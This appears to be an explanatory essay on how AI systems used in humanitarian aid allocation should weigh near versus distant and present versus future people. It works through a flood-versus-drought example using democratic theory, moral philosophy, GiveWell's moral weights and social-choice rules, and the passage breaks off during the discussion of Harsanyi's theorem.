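# Whose Values an AI System Should Serve When Its Decisions Affect Distant and Local People Differently

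## What kind of decision this is

Aid allocation is the division of money, food or other help among people who need it. Governments, United Nations agencies and charities do this all the time, and some now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of the work, such as forecasting where hunger will rise or estimating which households are poorest. There is seldom enough for everyone, so helping one group usually leaves another without help. The two groups may live in different countries or need help at different times, as when relief after this year's flood uses up money that could have protected people against a later drought. Whoever builds or runs an AI system for this work has to give it a rule for choosing who gets help. Most of the affected population, meaning everyone whose life the decision changes, never had a say in that rule.

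### From data to money

An allocation system, with or without AI, turns information about need into payments or deliveries. It starts with data such as household surveys, food prices and rainfall records. AFP reported that a UN-backed project showed two newer kinds of data at a summit in Geneva in July 2026: anonymised mobile-phone records that reveal where people are fleeing, and satellite images from which software maps damaged buildings. The system uses its data to estimate how badly off people are or will be, then ranks places or people accordingly. The budget determines how far down the ranking the help reaches. Finally, the system either makes a recommendation that an official must approve or releases the money itself, as in programmes where a forecast above an agreed threshold triggers payment.

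*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes the full sequence for households. The software converts the standard facts that aid agencies record about a family into scores on seven ethical criteria, combines the scores using weights, predicts outcomes and fills a queue for human review within the budget. A person sets the weights and can veto any result. Nowak has so far trained the model only on a simulated population, so it is still a design, and there is no evidence yet of how it performs in the field.

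Nowak's governing rule is that the system may build a queue but may not reject anyone on its own. This protects people less than it seems to, because if the money runs out two-thirds of the way down the queue, the households below that point get nothing even though nobody has rejected them. Reviewers can reorder the queue if they have enough time and information. Otherwise they will mostly confirm it, and whoever chose the weights will in effect have chosen the recipients.

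The ranking also depends on who is in the data. *Aid cuts erode humanitarian data as U.N. seeks $8B* (Heilprin, 2026) reported in October that monitoring systems, assessments and institutional records were at risk. A district with no recent survey is ranked on an old estimate or left out.

### Three levels, three roles for AI

Donors and agencies allocate aid at three levels. At the broadest, they decide how much goes to each country or crisis, such as Sudan or Haiti. Need only partly explains these decisions. The Center for Global Development's *The Global Collapse in Funding for the Food Insecure* attributes just under half of the variation in humanitarian funding to which country receives it. Between 2017 and 2022, in periods of food insecurity, Palestine and Yemen each received around $2 billion a year more than their numbers of food-insecure people would predict. Some of that gap may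 be justified, since help costs more in a war zone, and the paper does not argue that either should have received less. But it also cites research finding that media coverage and donors' strategic interests influence funding.

Within a country, an agency chooses between communities. In Somalia, where the UN's World Food Programme can reach only one in ten people in need, staff make this choice with the help of forecasts from the agency's HungerMap Live platform, according to UN News. Within a community, an agency chooses between households, and researchers have tried machine-learning models at this level in Togo and Bangladesh.

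Each level limits the ones below it. Even a perfect ranking of households does not help a poor family in a district that received no money, and a fair division among districts cannot make up for a country's small share. The level also matters in law. Nowak notes that the European Union's AI Act classifies systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to judge individual people's eligibility for essential benefits.

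AI can play different roles at any of these levels. A *forecasting model* estimates what will happen, such as how many people in a district will go hungry in three months. A *targeting model* estimates which places or households meet a definition of need and lists them. A *language-model adviser* works like a chatbot. An official describes the options in ordinary words, and the system returns a recommendation with reasons.

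The three kinds of system involve value judgements at different points. For a forecasting model, someone has to choose which harm to predict and how probable it must be before anyone acts. For a targeting model, someone has to define need, and a definition based on income will select different families from one based on diet or risk of death. These choices may be poor, but people can write them down and argue about them. A language-model adviser can make a recommendation that trades deaths this year against deaths in ten years without anyone having chosen how to weigh them. The model's leaning comes from its training, and an official who relies on the model would have to run tests to find out what that leaning is.

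### The shortage behind the choice

Each December the UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) publishes an overview of the coming year's aid plans and their cost. According to its *Global Humanitarian Overview 2026* (2025), 239 million people were in need at the time of its launch. Aid organisations aimed to help 135 million of them for $33 billion, which left 104 million outside the plan. Within the plan, they would first help 87 million people, a little over a third of all those in need, for $23 billion.

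OCHA made the core plan because it did not expect enough money. In the foreword, OCHA's head, Tom Fletcher, separates what aid organisations "should be funded to do" from their most urgent priorities if funds fall short. According to the United Nations' *Global Humanitarian Overview 2026* (2025), a record of the press briefing at the launch, Fletcher said the 2025 appeal had raised just $12 billion. Nowak puts the original request for that year at $47.4 billion.

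The 2026 plan has both a core request and a larger full request, which has caused some confusion. Bahgat (2025), in *UN sets 2026 aid appeal below 1% of global arms spending*, reported that the UN was cutting its appeal by more than half. That is true if one compares the $23 billion core with the full request for 2025, but the full request fell by about 30 per cent.

The count of people in need requires similar care. OCHA's *Global Humanitarian Overview 2025 Monthly Updates* (2025) put it at 300 million in October 2025. OCHA acknowledges that the drop to 239 million does not mean that suffering fell by a fifth. Analysts now count people in areas that score 3 or above on a five-tier severity scale, and several country and regional plans, which together had covered about 50 million people, have ended or are no longer part of the overview. In Burkina Faso the number in need fell by 25 per cent,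 which OCHA attributes mainly to the tighter criteria. A person can therefore drop out of the count with no change in her circumstances, and an AI system that uses the official count to measure need will leave her out too.

The money that funds such plans shrank sharply in 2025. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which keeps the statistics on government aid, counts grants plus the "gift portion" of cheap loans as official development assistance. OECD (2026) put the total from its main group of donors at $174.3 billion, down from $215.1 billion in 2024. After adjustment for inflation and exchange rates, the fall was 23.1 per cent, the largest on record. The OECD's more detailed note, *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026), attributes three-quarters of the decline to the United States. Humanitarian assistance fell faster than the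 total, by 35.8 per cent to $15.5 billion. The same governments counted as aid $23 billion spent on hosting refugees at home, so a good deal of "foreign" aid never leaves the donor country. These figures are preliminary, with final ones due in December 2026, and the OECD projects a further fall of 5.8 per cent for 2026.

The Center for Global Development reports that humanitarian funding worldwide fell from $37 billion in 2024 to $21 billion in 2025. This total overlaps with the earlier ones, so adding them together would count some money twice.

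| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $174.3 billion | All official aid from the OECD's main donor group in 2025, for emergencies and everything else |
| $15.5 billion | The humanitarian part of those governments' bilateral aid in 2025, which excludes their core contributions to international bodies |
| $21 billion | Humanitarian funding worldwide in 2025, inside and outside the UN's appeal |
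| $12 billion | Receipts of the UN-coordinated appeal for 2025 |
| $33 billion | The request, not the receipts, for 2026 |

OCHA's overview for 2027 is due in December 2026, but the large agencies have already lowered their plans for that year. *UN cuts food aid target despite looming hunger crisis* (Reuters, 2026) reports that WFP lowered the number of people it aims to help from 110 million to 91 million, out of 266 million who face acute hunger. *UN refugee agency seeks $7.1 billion in 2027* (Arab News, 2026) reports that the refugee agency is asking for $7.1 billion after raising $2.9 billion of the $8.5 billion it wanted for 2026.

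Aid charities have objected to the narrowing. Concern Worldwide US (2025) argued that people who are excluded today because their need is not yet extreme "will be more vulnerable tomorrow, next week or next month". The charity has an interest in larger budgets, and its statement is an argument rather than a measurement, but the logic is sound. Ranking by present severity puts a family whose situation is worsening fast below one already in extreme need, and it ignores what happens to the first family next year.

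### What it means to "serve" someone

Suppose an AI system serves a woman who keeps goats in a dry district. Her *preferences* are what she would choose, such as cash rather than sacks of grain. Her *interests* are what would make her life go better, whether or not she knows it. Her well contains a contaminant she cannot taste, so clean water is in her interest although she has never asked for it. Her *values* are her views about what is right, which she may hold even when they leave her worse off. For example, she believes that families with infants should get help before she does.

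A system that records only her preferences will send cash and overlook the well, while one that records only her interests may put her ahead of the families she thinks should come first. The differences grow for people further in the future. A child born in her district eight years from now will have an interest in water, but nobody can ask for that child's preference today.

The word "serve" is also ambiguous. It can mean obeying the operator, the fund or agency that runs the system and sets its instructions; giving the affected population what they want; or doing what is right, even where neither asked for it. Humanitarian planners work with all three ideas at once. In *The 2026 Global Humanitarian Overview*, a text that accompanies the overview itself, OCHA says it wants people's "preferences and priorities" to drive the response, and in Sudan communities' priorities fed directly into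 the plan for 2026. OCHA also bases the core plan on the moral principle that help should go first to those in most urgent distress. And it promises to follow people's preferences "within available resources", which donors limit.

The three often agree. They conflict when, for example, residents want to share a delivery equally, the agency's instructions reserve it for the poorest tenth, and the greatest need is in the next valley. If the system obeys its instructions, it leaves the moral question to the operator, who may not have thought about it. To satisfy the people affected, it needs to know who they are and have a way to settle their disagreements. To do what is right, it needs an account of what is right, which someone with their own views has to write.

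Nowak proposes instead that a distribution rule in software should reflect the judgement of many cultures rather than its author's preference. That would make the rule less parochial, but the people who supply the judgements may not be the people who live with the results. The rule would therefore serve the public's values, but not necessarily the recipients'.

### A worked example

Emergencies differ in how fast they cause harm. In a *sudden-onset* crisis, such as an earthquake or a flash flood, most of the damage comes within minutes or days. The earthquake that struck eastern Afghanistan on 31 August 2025 killed over 2,150 people, by OCHA's count. A *slow-onset* crisis, such as a drought, builds over months or years. The distinction is about speed, not predictability, since forecasters can often see a flood coming but nobody can give the date of an earthquake. Many emergencies fit neither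 type. In 18 of the 24 countries with a full UN response plan in 2025, international humanitarian action had already lasted more than ten years.

In this invented case, a fund has a fixed sum to spend on two crises, one of each type. A flood has just hit a community near the fund and its donors, and relief there would avert 100 deaths now. A distant region is slowly drying out, and water works there would avert 300 deaths in ten years' time if a severe drought comes. The probability of such a drought is one half, so the expected number of deaths averted is 0.5 × 300 = 150. The fund can spend the whole sum on one crisis or split it evenly, and for simplicity half the money buys half the benefit in each place.

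| Option | Deaths averted now, nearby | Deaths averted in ten years, far away |
|---|---|---|
| Flood relief | 100 | 0 |
| Water works | 0 | 300 if the drought comes, otherwise 0 (150 expected) |
| Even split | 50 | 150 if the drought comes, otherwise 0 (75 expected) |

The example assumes all these numbers are known and counts only deaths averted, so it leaves out any good the water works would do in a decade without a severe drought. The fund's managers describe the three options to an AI system and ask it which to choose.

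## Whose interests count, and whether nearness adds weight

In the worked example, the water works would avert 150 expected deaths and flood relief 100, so an AI system instructed to minimise expected deaths would recommend the water works. People in the flooded community might object that nobody asked them, or that a fund should look after its neighbours first. The managers could respond by changing the constituency, meaning the people whose preferences or interests the system takes as input. They could also give a nearby life more weight than a distant one.

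### Drawing up the list of voters

Suppose the managers decide to hold a vote. They need a list of voters, but they cannot vote on that list, because that vote would need its own list. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (Arrhenius, 2004) states it as the question of who may take part in which decisions. *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos* (Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson, 2021) distinguishes the regress from a second difficulty, the worry that neither the concept of democracy nor our reasons for caring about democracy determine who "the people" are.

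Most electorates are territorial, and people who already have a vote seldom want to share it. Goodin, a critic of territorial electorates, gives the best defence of them in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, the opening chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024). People who live close together tend to deal with one another more often, over more matters, more deeply and with more certainty than people who live far apart, so they have good reason to make rules together. On Goodin's account, nearness matters only because it usually comes with such dealings. Where decisions in one country regularly and deeply affect people in another, the same reasons support giving the people affected a vote.

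The *all-affected principle* gives a say to everyone a decision affects, wherever they live. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to the basic intuition that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives.

The principle is hard to apply because who is affected depends on the outcome, and the outcome depends on who votes. Suppose the fund chooses flood relief. Nothing changes in the distant region, so one could argue that the decision did not affect its residents and that they had no claim to a vote. But if they had voted, the fund might have chosen the water works, which would have affected them a great deal. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Goodin concluded that the principle makes sense only if it covers everyone whom the decision could *possibly* affect, under any option that might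 come up. A fund that could spend its money anywhere would then have to consult nearly everyone on Earth.

Under the *all-subjected principle*, the people who must obey a rule should have a say in making it. This also covers more people than it first appears to, since states claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism. But the principle fits an aid fund badly, because the fund makes no laws and neither the flooded district nor the dry region has to obey it. If the money comes from taxes, only the taxpayers are compelled, so the principle would give them a say but exclude the people who might die.

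*Democracy and Proportionality*, by Brighouse and Fleurbaey, proposes that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it, meaning how much the decision affects their interests. Strong feelings alone do not create a stake. Equal votes are a special case, suitable for general elections in which everyone has a roughly equal stake. Someone with no stake should have no vote, so a town rather than the whole nation should decide purely local matters. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also think the principle calls for some kind of world government, because so many issues now have worldwide consequences.

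### The rules applied to the fund

The worked example needs a few more numbers before these rules give different answers. Suppose 20,000 people live in the flooded district and 10,000 in the distant region, and each person votes for whatever most improves their own chance of survival. Suppose also that 100 of the 300 people whom the water works would save in a drought are children who do not exist yet.

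| Who votes, and how | For flood relief | For the water works | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded district only, one vote each | 20,000 | 0 | Flood relief |
| Both places, one vote each | 20,000 | 10,000 | Flood relief |
| Both places, votes in proportion to stakes | 100 | 100 | Tie |
| The same, with trustees voting for future children | 100 | 150 | Water works |
| Both places and 50,000 donors who side with their neighbours, one vote each | 70,000 | 10,000 | Flood relief |

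Each person's stake is the expected number of lives saved in their group divided by the group's size. Flood relief would save 100 of the district's 20,000 residents, so each has a 1 in 200 chance of being saved. The water works would save 200 of the region's 10,000 living residents if the drought comes, which has a probability of one half, so each has a 1 in 100 chance. A resident of the region therefore gets twice the voting weight of a resident of the district, and each group's total weight is 100. Trustees for the future children add another 0.5 × 100 = 50 to the total for the water works.

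Consulting people in the distant region does not help them if the other side has more voters. If the managers instead weight votes by how much each person has at stake, the result depends on whether anyone votes on behalf of children who do not exist yet. Donors matter only if all votes count equally. Their own lives are not at risk, so weighting by stakes would give them almost no say over the money they gave. If the fund told them this, they might give less the next year.

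When stakes are chances of survival, the weighted vote gives the same result as adding up expected deaths. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a general version of this. If each person's voting weight equals what she stands to gain or lose between two options, and everyone votes in their own interest, the majority will favour the option with the higher total of individual interests, even where that total gives extra weight to the worst-off. They argue that voting is still useful when the organisers already know the stakes, because a stake measures how much someone could gain or lose but not which option she would gain from. In the invented case, it is obvious which option each person would gain from, so the vote adds little. It would add more if residents disagreed about, for example, whether they wanted wells or help to move away.

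Someone still has to measure the stakes, and Goodin warns that people will exaggerate theirs if officials simply ask. He prefers to give everyone one vote for representatives who handle many matters, so that a person with little at stake in one matter will have more at stake in another. He concedes that this may fail for a single-purpose body such as a water board, and an aid fund is a similar body.

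### Objections and replies

Many critics think the all-affected principle is unworkable because it includes too many people. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* treats Goodin's expansive reading as the only coherent one and concludes that the principle then cannot draw boundaries, which was its original purpose. Song, in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, argues for keeping the state as the democratic unit because the rival principles neglect the conditions democracy needs.

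One reply is to count only serious effects. The second chapter of Fung and Gray's collection limits the principle to people's essential interests in developing and governing their own lives, which depend on things like food, shelter and security. Failing to get into a new film would not count. The same chapter notes that people can have a say through public argument, legal standing or representation by an advocacy group, as well as by voting. Goodin would keep local bodies for local matters and add a higher tier for decisions that cross borders.

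It is also easier to count a large population's interests than to ask everyone's opinion. An AI system can include every household in a distant region in its estimate of expected deaths without holding a vote there, but then somebody else decides what those households need.

The circularity is easier to deal with if one accepts a long list of voters. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether the principle should cover people whom a decision actually affects, probably affects or possibly affects. Only the "actually" version requires anyone to know the outcome in advance. A fund could write down the options it is considering and give a vote to everyone whom any of them would seriously affect. Much of the power then moves to whoever writes the options. A third region that needed help just as badly would have no say if it was left out of them.

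People who do not exist yet cannot speak under any of these rules. Brighouse and Fleurbaey answer that trustees should still represent future people's interests in proportion to their stakes, and they would make the electorate as a whole the trustee. This is risky in the worked example, because two-thirds of the electorate live in the flooded district and would be voting against their own interest.

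Tännsjö, by contrast, argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that we cannot affect people who live several generations after us, so leaving them out does not breach the principle. Such claims usually rest on an argument that the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous, that today's choices change who meets whom and therefore which people come to exist. Someone who would otherwise never have existed can hardly complain of being worse off. Whatever its merits over centuries, the argument has little force over ten years, because most of the people the drought would kill are alive now and the others will be their children. Tännsjö himself excludes close descendants from his claim, since ordinary parental concern already covers them.

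### What a nearby life would have to count for

The managers might accept that everyone's interests count and still think that neighbours' interests count for more. Let *w* be the weight of a nearby life when a distant life has a weight of 1. Flood relief then scores 100*w*, the water works 150 and the even split 50*w* + 75. Flood relief wins only if *w* is more than 1.5. The split never wins outright, and all three options tie when *w* is 1.5.

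A weight of 1.5 means that saving two people nearby is as good as saving three far away. The threshold is 3*p*, where *p* is the probability of drought, so a certain drought would raise it to 3 and a one-in-three chance would lower it to 1. It also falls to 1 if the managers leave out the future children, and then any preference for neighbours, however small, decides the choice. Discounting later deaths would lower the threshold further.

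The best-known case for keeping *w* at 1 is Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), which he wrote in response to the refugee crisis in East Bengal. His argument runs as follows:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. By giving to relief, people in rich countries can prevent such suffering and death without a comparable sacrifice.
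4. They therefore ought to give.

Singer supports the second premise with the example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by should wade in and pull the child out, even if it means getting muddy clothes. The premise makes no exception for distance, so it applies equally to a child thousands of miles away. Singer allows that we may be more likely to help someone we can see, but he denies that this psychological fact makes the nearer person's claim any stronger.

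The fund's donors have already given the money, and it costs them the same wherever it goes. The standard objection to Singer, that his principle is too demanding because there is always another child to save, therefore doesn't apply to the fund. The argument for applying Singer to the fund relies only on his claim about distance, so anyone who rejects that claim needs a reason why nearness itself, or something that comes with it, should count.

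### Reasons for partiality

Samuel Scheffler argued in *Relationships and Responsibilities* (1997) that valuing a friendship for its own sake partly means seeing the friend's needs as reasons to act that a stranger's needs are not. People who have good grounds to value a relationship therefore have special responsibilities within it. They owe their friends more than they owe strangers, even though their friends' lives are worth no more. Scheffler also took seriously the objection that such duties help people who are already fortunate in their friends. For example, they would favor a flooded community with donors next door over a dry region that may have none.

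David Miller extended the argument to nations. In *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), he argued that fellow nationals owe one another more than they owe outsiders, because membership in a nation is valuable in itself and partly consists in these duties. He also argued that everyone is entitled to a minimum of basic human rights, and that outsiders can have a duty to help where that minimum is missing. Lives are at risk whichever place the fund chooses, so this minimum alone does not decide where the money should go. Miller also holds nations partly responsible for their own circumstances, which can count against helping the nearby community. If the flooded community has a government that can afford to help it and the dry region does not, the dry region needs the fund's money more.

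In *Intricate Ethics* (2007), Frances Kamm examined whether distance matters apart from relationships. She objected that the usual comparison between a child in a pond and a child overseas changes more than distance, since the near child is typically visible and the passer-by is often the only possible rescuer. She therefore built pairs of cases that differ only in distance. In each case, a visitor to a foreign country is the only person who can save a child, and the sacrifice required and the certainty of success are the same. She thought the duty to help the nearer child was still stronger. Her evidence is her own judgement about the cases, so readers who do not share it have little reason to accept her conclusion.

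Kamm's view also has unclear implications for a fund, because she was concerned with a person's distance from someone in danger. A fund has an office, donors in several places and perhaps a warehouse near the dry region, and an AI system that advises it runs on servers with no moral connection to either place. Scheffler's and Miller's arguments raise a similar problem, because the duties they describe belong to people with particular ties. A village association could plausibly act on its members' duties to one another, but an international fund with donors in forty countries could not, unless it had promised those donors that it would spend their money locally. None of these philosophers supplies a number, so a manager could not use their work to justify a weight of 1.6 rather than 1.4.

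### Practical reasons and the rule of need

Many reasons for helping people nearby are practical. Local staff may know which road is open, delivery costs less over a short distance, and residents can complain in person if the work is bad. Singer accepted that better knowledge could justify helping the nearer person first, but he thought fast transport and experts on the ground had largely removed that advantage. In politics, the principle of *subsidiarity* similarly holds that local bodies should handle whatever they can handle well. Goodin thinks this principle is still roughly right for many matters, because neighbours affect one another most of the time.

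Such reasons do not support a higher *w*. If aid is cheaper or more accurate nearby, each dollar saves more people there, and the estimate of 100 deaths averted should already reflect this. An AI system that multiplied that estimate by 1.5 "because local aid works better" would count the same advantage twice. Subsidiarity concerns who should make a decision, and the dry region's residents may well be the best people to plan their own water works with money from elsewhere.

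The code of conduct that the Red Cross movement and large aid charities adopted in 1994 commits them to setting priorities "on the basis of need alone", whatever the recipient's nationality. This gives nearness no extra weight, so *w* is 1. It does not necessarily favour the water works, though, because the Red Cross's principle of impartiality also gives priority to the most urgent cases of distress, and the flood is killing people now. Managers who follow these rules can therefore choose flood relief because it is urgent, but not because it is close to home.

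### GiveWell's attempt to set weights

GiveWell is an American organisation that looks for highly cost-effective charities and directs donations to them. It directed $397 million to health and development programmes in 2024, according to IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power*. To compare a programme that saves lives with one that raises incomes, GiveWell has to decide how much each outcome is worth relative to the other, and it publishes the values it uses.

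GiveWell (2025) assigns *moral weights* to outcomes, measured in units of the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. It values preventing a death at 134 units for a five-year-old, 86 for a forty-year-old, 84 for a newborn and 12 for someone over 80. The weights depend on age and outcome, and GiveWell lists no separate weight for nearness.

They could still change the fund's decision. Suppose the flood would kill only five-year-olds and the drought only forty-year-olds. Flood relief would then score 100 × 134 = 13,400 and the water works 150 × 86 = 12,900, so flood relief would win even without any preference for neighbours. If the ages were reversed, the water works would win by 20,100 to 8,600.

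GiveWell's staff used to set the weights themselves. In August 2019 the weights were 47 for a child under five and 85 for anyone older. But the staff knew little about the lives of the people they aimed to help, and the weights shifted as employees came and went. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Beneficiary Preferences Survey (2019)* describes a grant of $474,374 to IDinsight, a research and data company, to ask people in poor countries instead. IDinsight ran four small pilots in Kwale County, Kenya, and found that answers depended heavily on how interviewers framed the questions.

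GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) describes interviews held between May and September 2019 with about 1,820 people living in extreme poverty in Kenya and Ghana. In one of the two main methods, interviewers asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 over ten years and a medicine that would cut this to 15. People said they would pay an average of $204 to protect a child under five and $169 to protect someone older. Dividing these amounts by the reduction in risk gives about $41,000 and $34,000 per death averted.

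In the other, people chose between programmes for their own community. For example, one programme saved six young children and gave $1,000 each to five families, while the alternative saved five children and gave $1,000 each to ten families. About 38 per cent always chose to save more children, even when the alternative was $10 million in cash transfers. Another 8 per cent always chose the cash, and 54 per cent switched at some point.

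| Source of the weights | Death of a child under five | Death of an older person |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's staff, August 2019 | 47 | 85 |
| Survey, willingness to pay | 143 | 118 |
| Survey, choice between programmes | 318 | 167 |

Respondents clearly valued saving lives, especially young children's lives, more highly than GiveWell's staff had. The exact numbers are much less reliable. Only about 34 per cent of respondents could say whether 1 in 100 or 2 in 1,000 was the larger risk. In an earlier pilot, making the imaginary vaccine 30 times as effective only doubled what people would pay for it. Some respondents may also have refused the cash to avoid seeming callous to an interviewer.

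GiveWell responded by setting both figures at 100, citing the survey and separate arguments for putting more weight on health. It wanted finer distinctions by age than the survey could provide, so the next year it asked roughly 70 of its largest donors whom they would rather save. It gave donors' views 60 per cent of the weight and gave 10 per cent to one staff member's earlier figures, which stood in for the staff as a whole (GiveWell, 2020). It gave the other 30 per cent to *years of life lost*, a standard count of how many years a death takes away, partly as a substitute for the survey, whose results by age were too erratic to use directly.

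This blend determined only how the weights vary with age. GiveWell kept the exchange rate between lives and income at roughly its 2019 level. The people surveyed in Kenya and Ghana therefore helped to raise the value of a life relative to income, while donors had the most influence on whose lives count for more. IDinsight suggests that GiveWell's approach might place it "among the world's most democratic private philanthropic foundations". That may be true, since few foundations ask recipients such questions, but GiveWell still made the decision, using recipients' answers as evidence. IDinsight also carried out the survey for GiveWell, so it is not a neutral judge.

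GiveWell has since tried to improve on the survey. *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* describes a further grant of $299,083 and puts the chance that GiveWell would fund a full follow-up survey at 70 per cent. GiveWell currently values a young child's life at 116 times a year of doubled consumption, and it gave only a 15 per cent chance that such a survey would change this ratio by more than half.

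IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports on the pilots in Kenya and India. Interviewers checked more carefully that people understood the questions, gave them time to think and tried techniques meant to reward honest answers. None of this made the answers more consistent. Roughly a quarter of respondents still said that no number of cash transfers would persuade them to give up one child's life. IDinsight recommended keeping the 2019 question about willingness to pay and reported that GiveWell was preparing to collect more data.

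For now, GiveWell uses weights that it calls unsatisfactory. GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* acknowledges that many people, including some of its own staff, value the outcomes very differently, and it offers a tool with which donors can enter their own figures. Averaging cannot resolve the disagreement with people who think a life has no price in cash, because they reject the idea of an exchange rate altogether. The respondents were choosing between programmes for their own community and were not asked about distance, so their choices offer no guidance on what *w* should be.

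### A fair procedure instead of a right answer

People who cannot agree on the weights might still agree on a way of choosing them. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, made this case in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), a paper on alignment, the task of making AI systems act according to human values. He argued that people will go on disagreeing about morality and that nobody should use a machine to impose their view on everyone else. He concluded that designers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair, rather than for the one true morality.

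He considered several ways of finding them. One is to look for values that many moral traditions share, such as basic human rights. For the fund, this gives a duty to save lives but does not set *w*. Another is John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the people at risk, near or far, would want the fund to prevent as many deaths as possible. A third is to combine people's views by voting or a similar method.

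Each has its critics. A follower of Scheffler can object that the veil hides the very relationships that give people special duties, so it is hardly neutral between partiality and impartiality. Voting brings back the boundary problem, since a vote can be fair to everyone who takes part and still leave out the dry region. Others doubt that fair procedure matters most. Writing about democracy rather than AI, Richard Arneson, whom Brighouse and Fleurbaey cite, argued that power over other people is justified only as stewardship of their interests. On that view, a fair vote that let 150 people die to save 100 would still be wrong.

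What engineers build can also differ from a procedure that is fair on paper. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender, then trained models on the ratings. Men rated the answers as 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and models trained on different groups' ratings behaved differently. The method of handling disagreement had a larger effect. Training on all the ratings, including conflicting ones, reduced toxic output by about 53 per cent more than training on the majority's verdict. Both methods can seem fair, and an engineer could choose between them without seeing the choice as a moral one. The study did not concern aid, and its participants came from two countries that give aid rather than receive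 it.

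## How conflicting preferences are combined into one decision

Even with agreement on who has a say, the fund's managers need an *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns those people's conflicting preferences into one decision. Suppose they ask a sample of people to rate how good each option would be, from 0 to 1. Sixty per cent of the sample live near the flood and forty per cent in the drying region. People near the flood see some value in the water works because they care what happens elsewhere, but people in the drying region see none in flood relief.

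| Option | Value to people near the flood (60%) | Value to people far away (40%) | Borda score | Average value | Value to the worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood relief | 1 | 0 | **0.60** | 0.60 | 0 |
| Even split | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | **0.5** |
| Water works | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 | **0.64** | 0.4 |

An option's *Borda score* is how often people prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. Sixty per cent of people prefer flood relief to both the split and the water works, so flood relief scores 0.60 and wins. The *utilitarian rule* chooses the option with the highest average value, which is the water works at 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.64. The *maximin rule* chooses the option whose worst-off group does best. Flood relief leaves the distant group with 0 and the water works leave the nearby group with 0.4, so the split wins with 0.5.

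The Borda rule uses only the order in which each person ranks the options. If people near the flood valued the water works at 0.69 instead of 0.4, their ranking and the result would stay the same, although they would have much less to lose. The utilitarian rule accounts for such differences, but it assumes that 0.1 on one person's scale is worth as much as 0.1 on another's, and that a large enough gain to some people can justify a loss to others.

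Group size does not affect the result under maximin, so the split would still win if the distant group made up one per cent of the sample. The result does depend on which options are available. If the fund could divide the money in any proportion and the value to each group changed linearly with the division, the maximin choice would be 37.5 per cent for flood relief and the rest for the water works, which leaves both groups at 0.625.

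### Slightly worse options and Arrow's theorem

Now suppose the engineers behind the water works submit two more versions, one with costlier pumps and one that would also open late. Everyone ranks these just below the original, and nobody changes how they rank the other options.

| Option | Borda score with three options | Borda score with five options |
|---|---|---|
| Flood relief | **0.60** | 0.60 |
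| Even split | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Water works | 0.40 | **0.70** |
| Water works, costlier pumps | – | 0.45 |
| Water works, costlier pumps and late | – | 0.20 |

The water works now win because everyone prefers them to the two inferior versions. Whoever writes the list of options can therefore change the result without persuading anyone. The effect is weaker if people barely notice the differences between the versions. If they chose at random among the three, the water works would score only 0.45 and flood relief would still win. The utilitarian and maximin results do not change in either case.

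The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule based on rankings can avoid every problem of this kind. He considered rules that take any set of individual rankings of three or more options and produce a consistent group ranking. He asked for three further properties:

1. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
2. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
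3. No single person's preferences always prevail.

No rule has all of these properties. The Borda rule lacks the second, as the engineers' extra versions show. Majority votes between pairs of options have it, but they can produce a cycle. Suppose a third of people rank flood first, split second and water third, another third rank split first, water second and flood third, and the rest rank water first, flood second and split third. Then majorities prefer flood to split, split to water, and water to flood.

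Arrow's proof works by finding ever smaller groups that always get their way. Call a group *decisive* if the overall ranking follows its members whenever they agree. Everyone together is decisive, by the first property. Now divide any decisive group into two parts, A and B, and suppose people rank the options like this:

- A: flood, split, water
- B: split, water, flood
- everyone else: water, flood, split

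A and B both prefer the split to the water works, so the overall ranking must also put the split above the water works. If it also puts the split above flood relief, B prevails on that pair against everyone else. If it does not, flood relief must rank above the water works, and A prevails on that pair against everyone else. By the second property, that part of the group prevails on its pair wherever people place the remaining option, and a further step extends this to every pair. Either A or B is therefore decisive on its own. Dividing the decisive part again and again eventually leaves one decisive person, which violates the third property.

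The theorem shows that a rule must fail for some set of rankings, but those rankings may be rare. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of voting and auction rules that computers learn from data, points out that guarantees that must hold in every case can be too pessimistic, because they exclude rules that work well on realistic data. In the worked example, majority voting has no circle to resolve, because flood relief beats every alternative by 60 to 40, with or without the extra versions.

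### Adding up welfare

Arrow's rules use only rankings, so one way to avoid his impossibility result is to use information about how much people gain or lose. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up those gains and losses. His 1955 theorem concerns gambles, such as water works that save lives only if a drought comes. Harsanyi assumed that each person ranks gambles by expected utility, meaning the average of the outcomes' values weighted by their probabilities, and that the fund does so too. He also assumed that if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, the fund is indifferent as well. It follows that the fund must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

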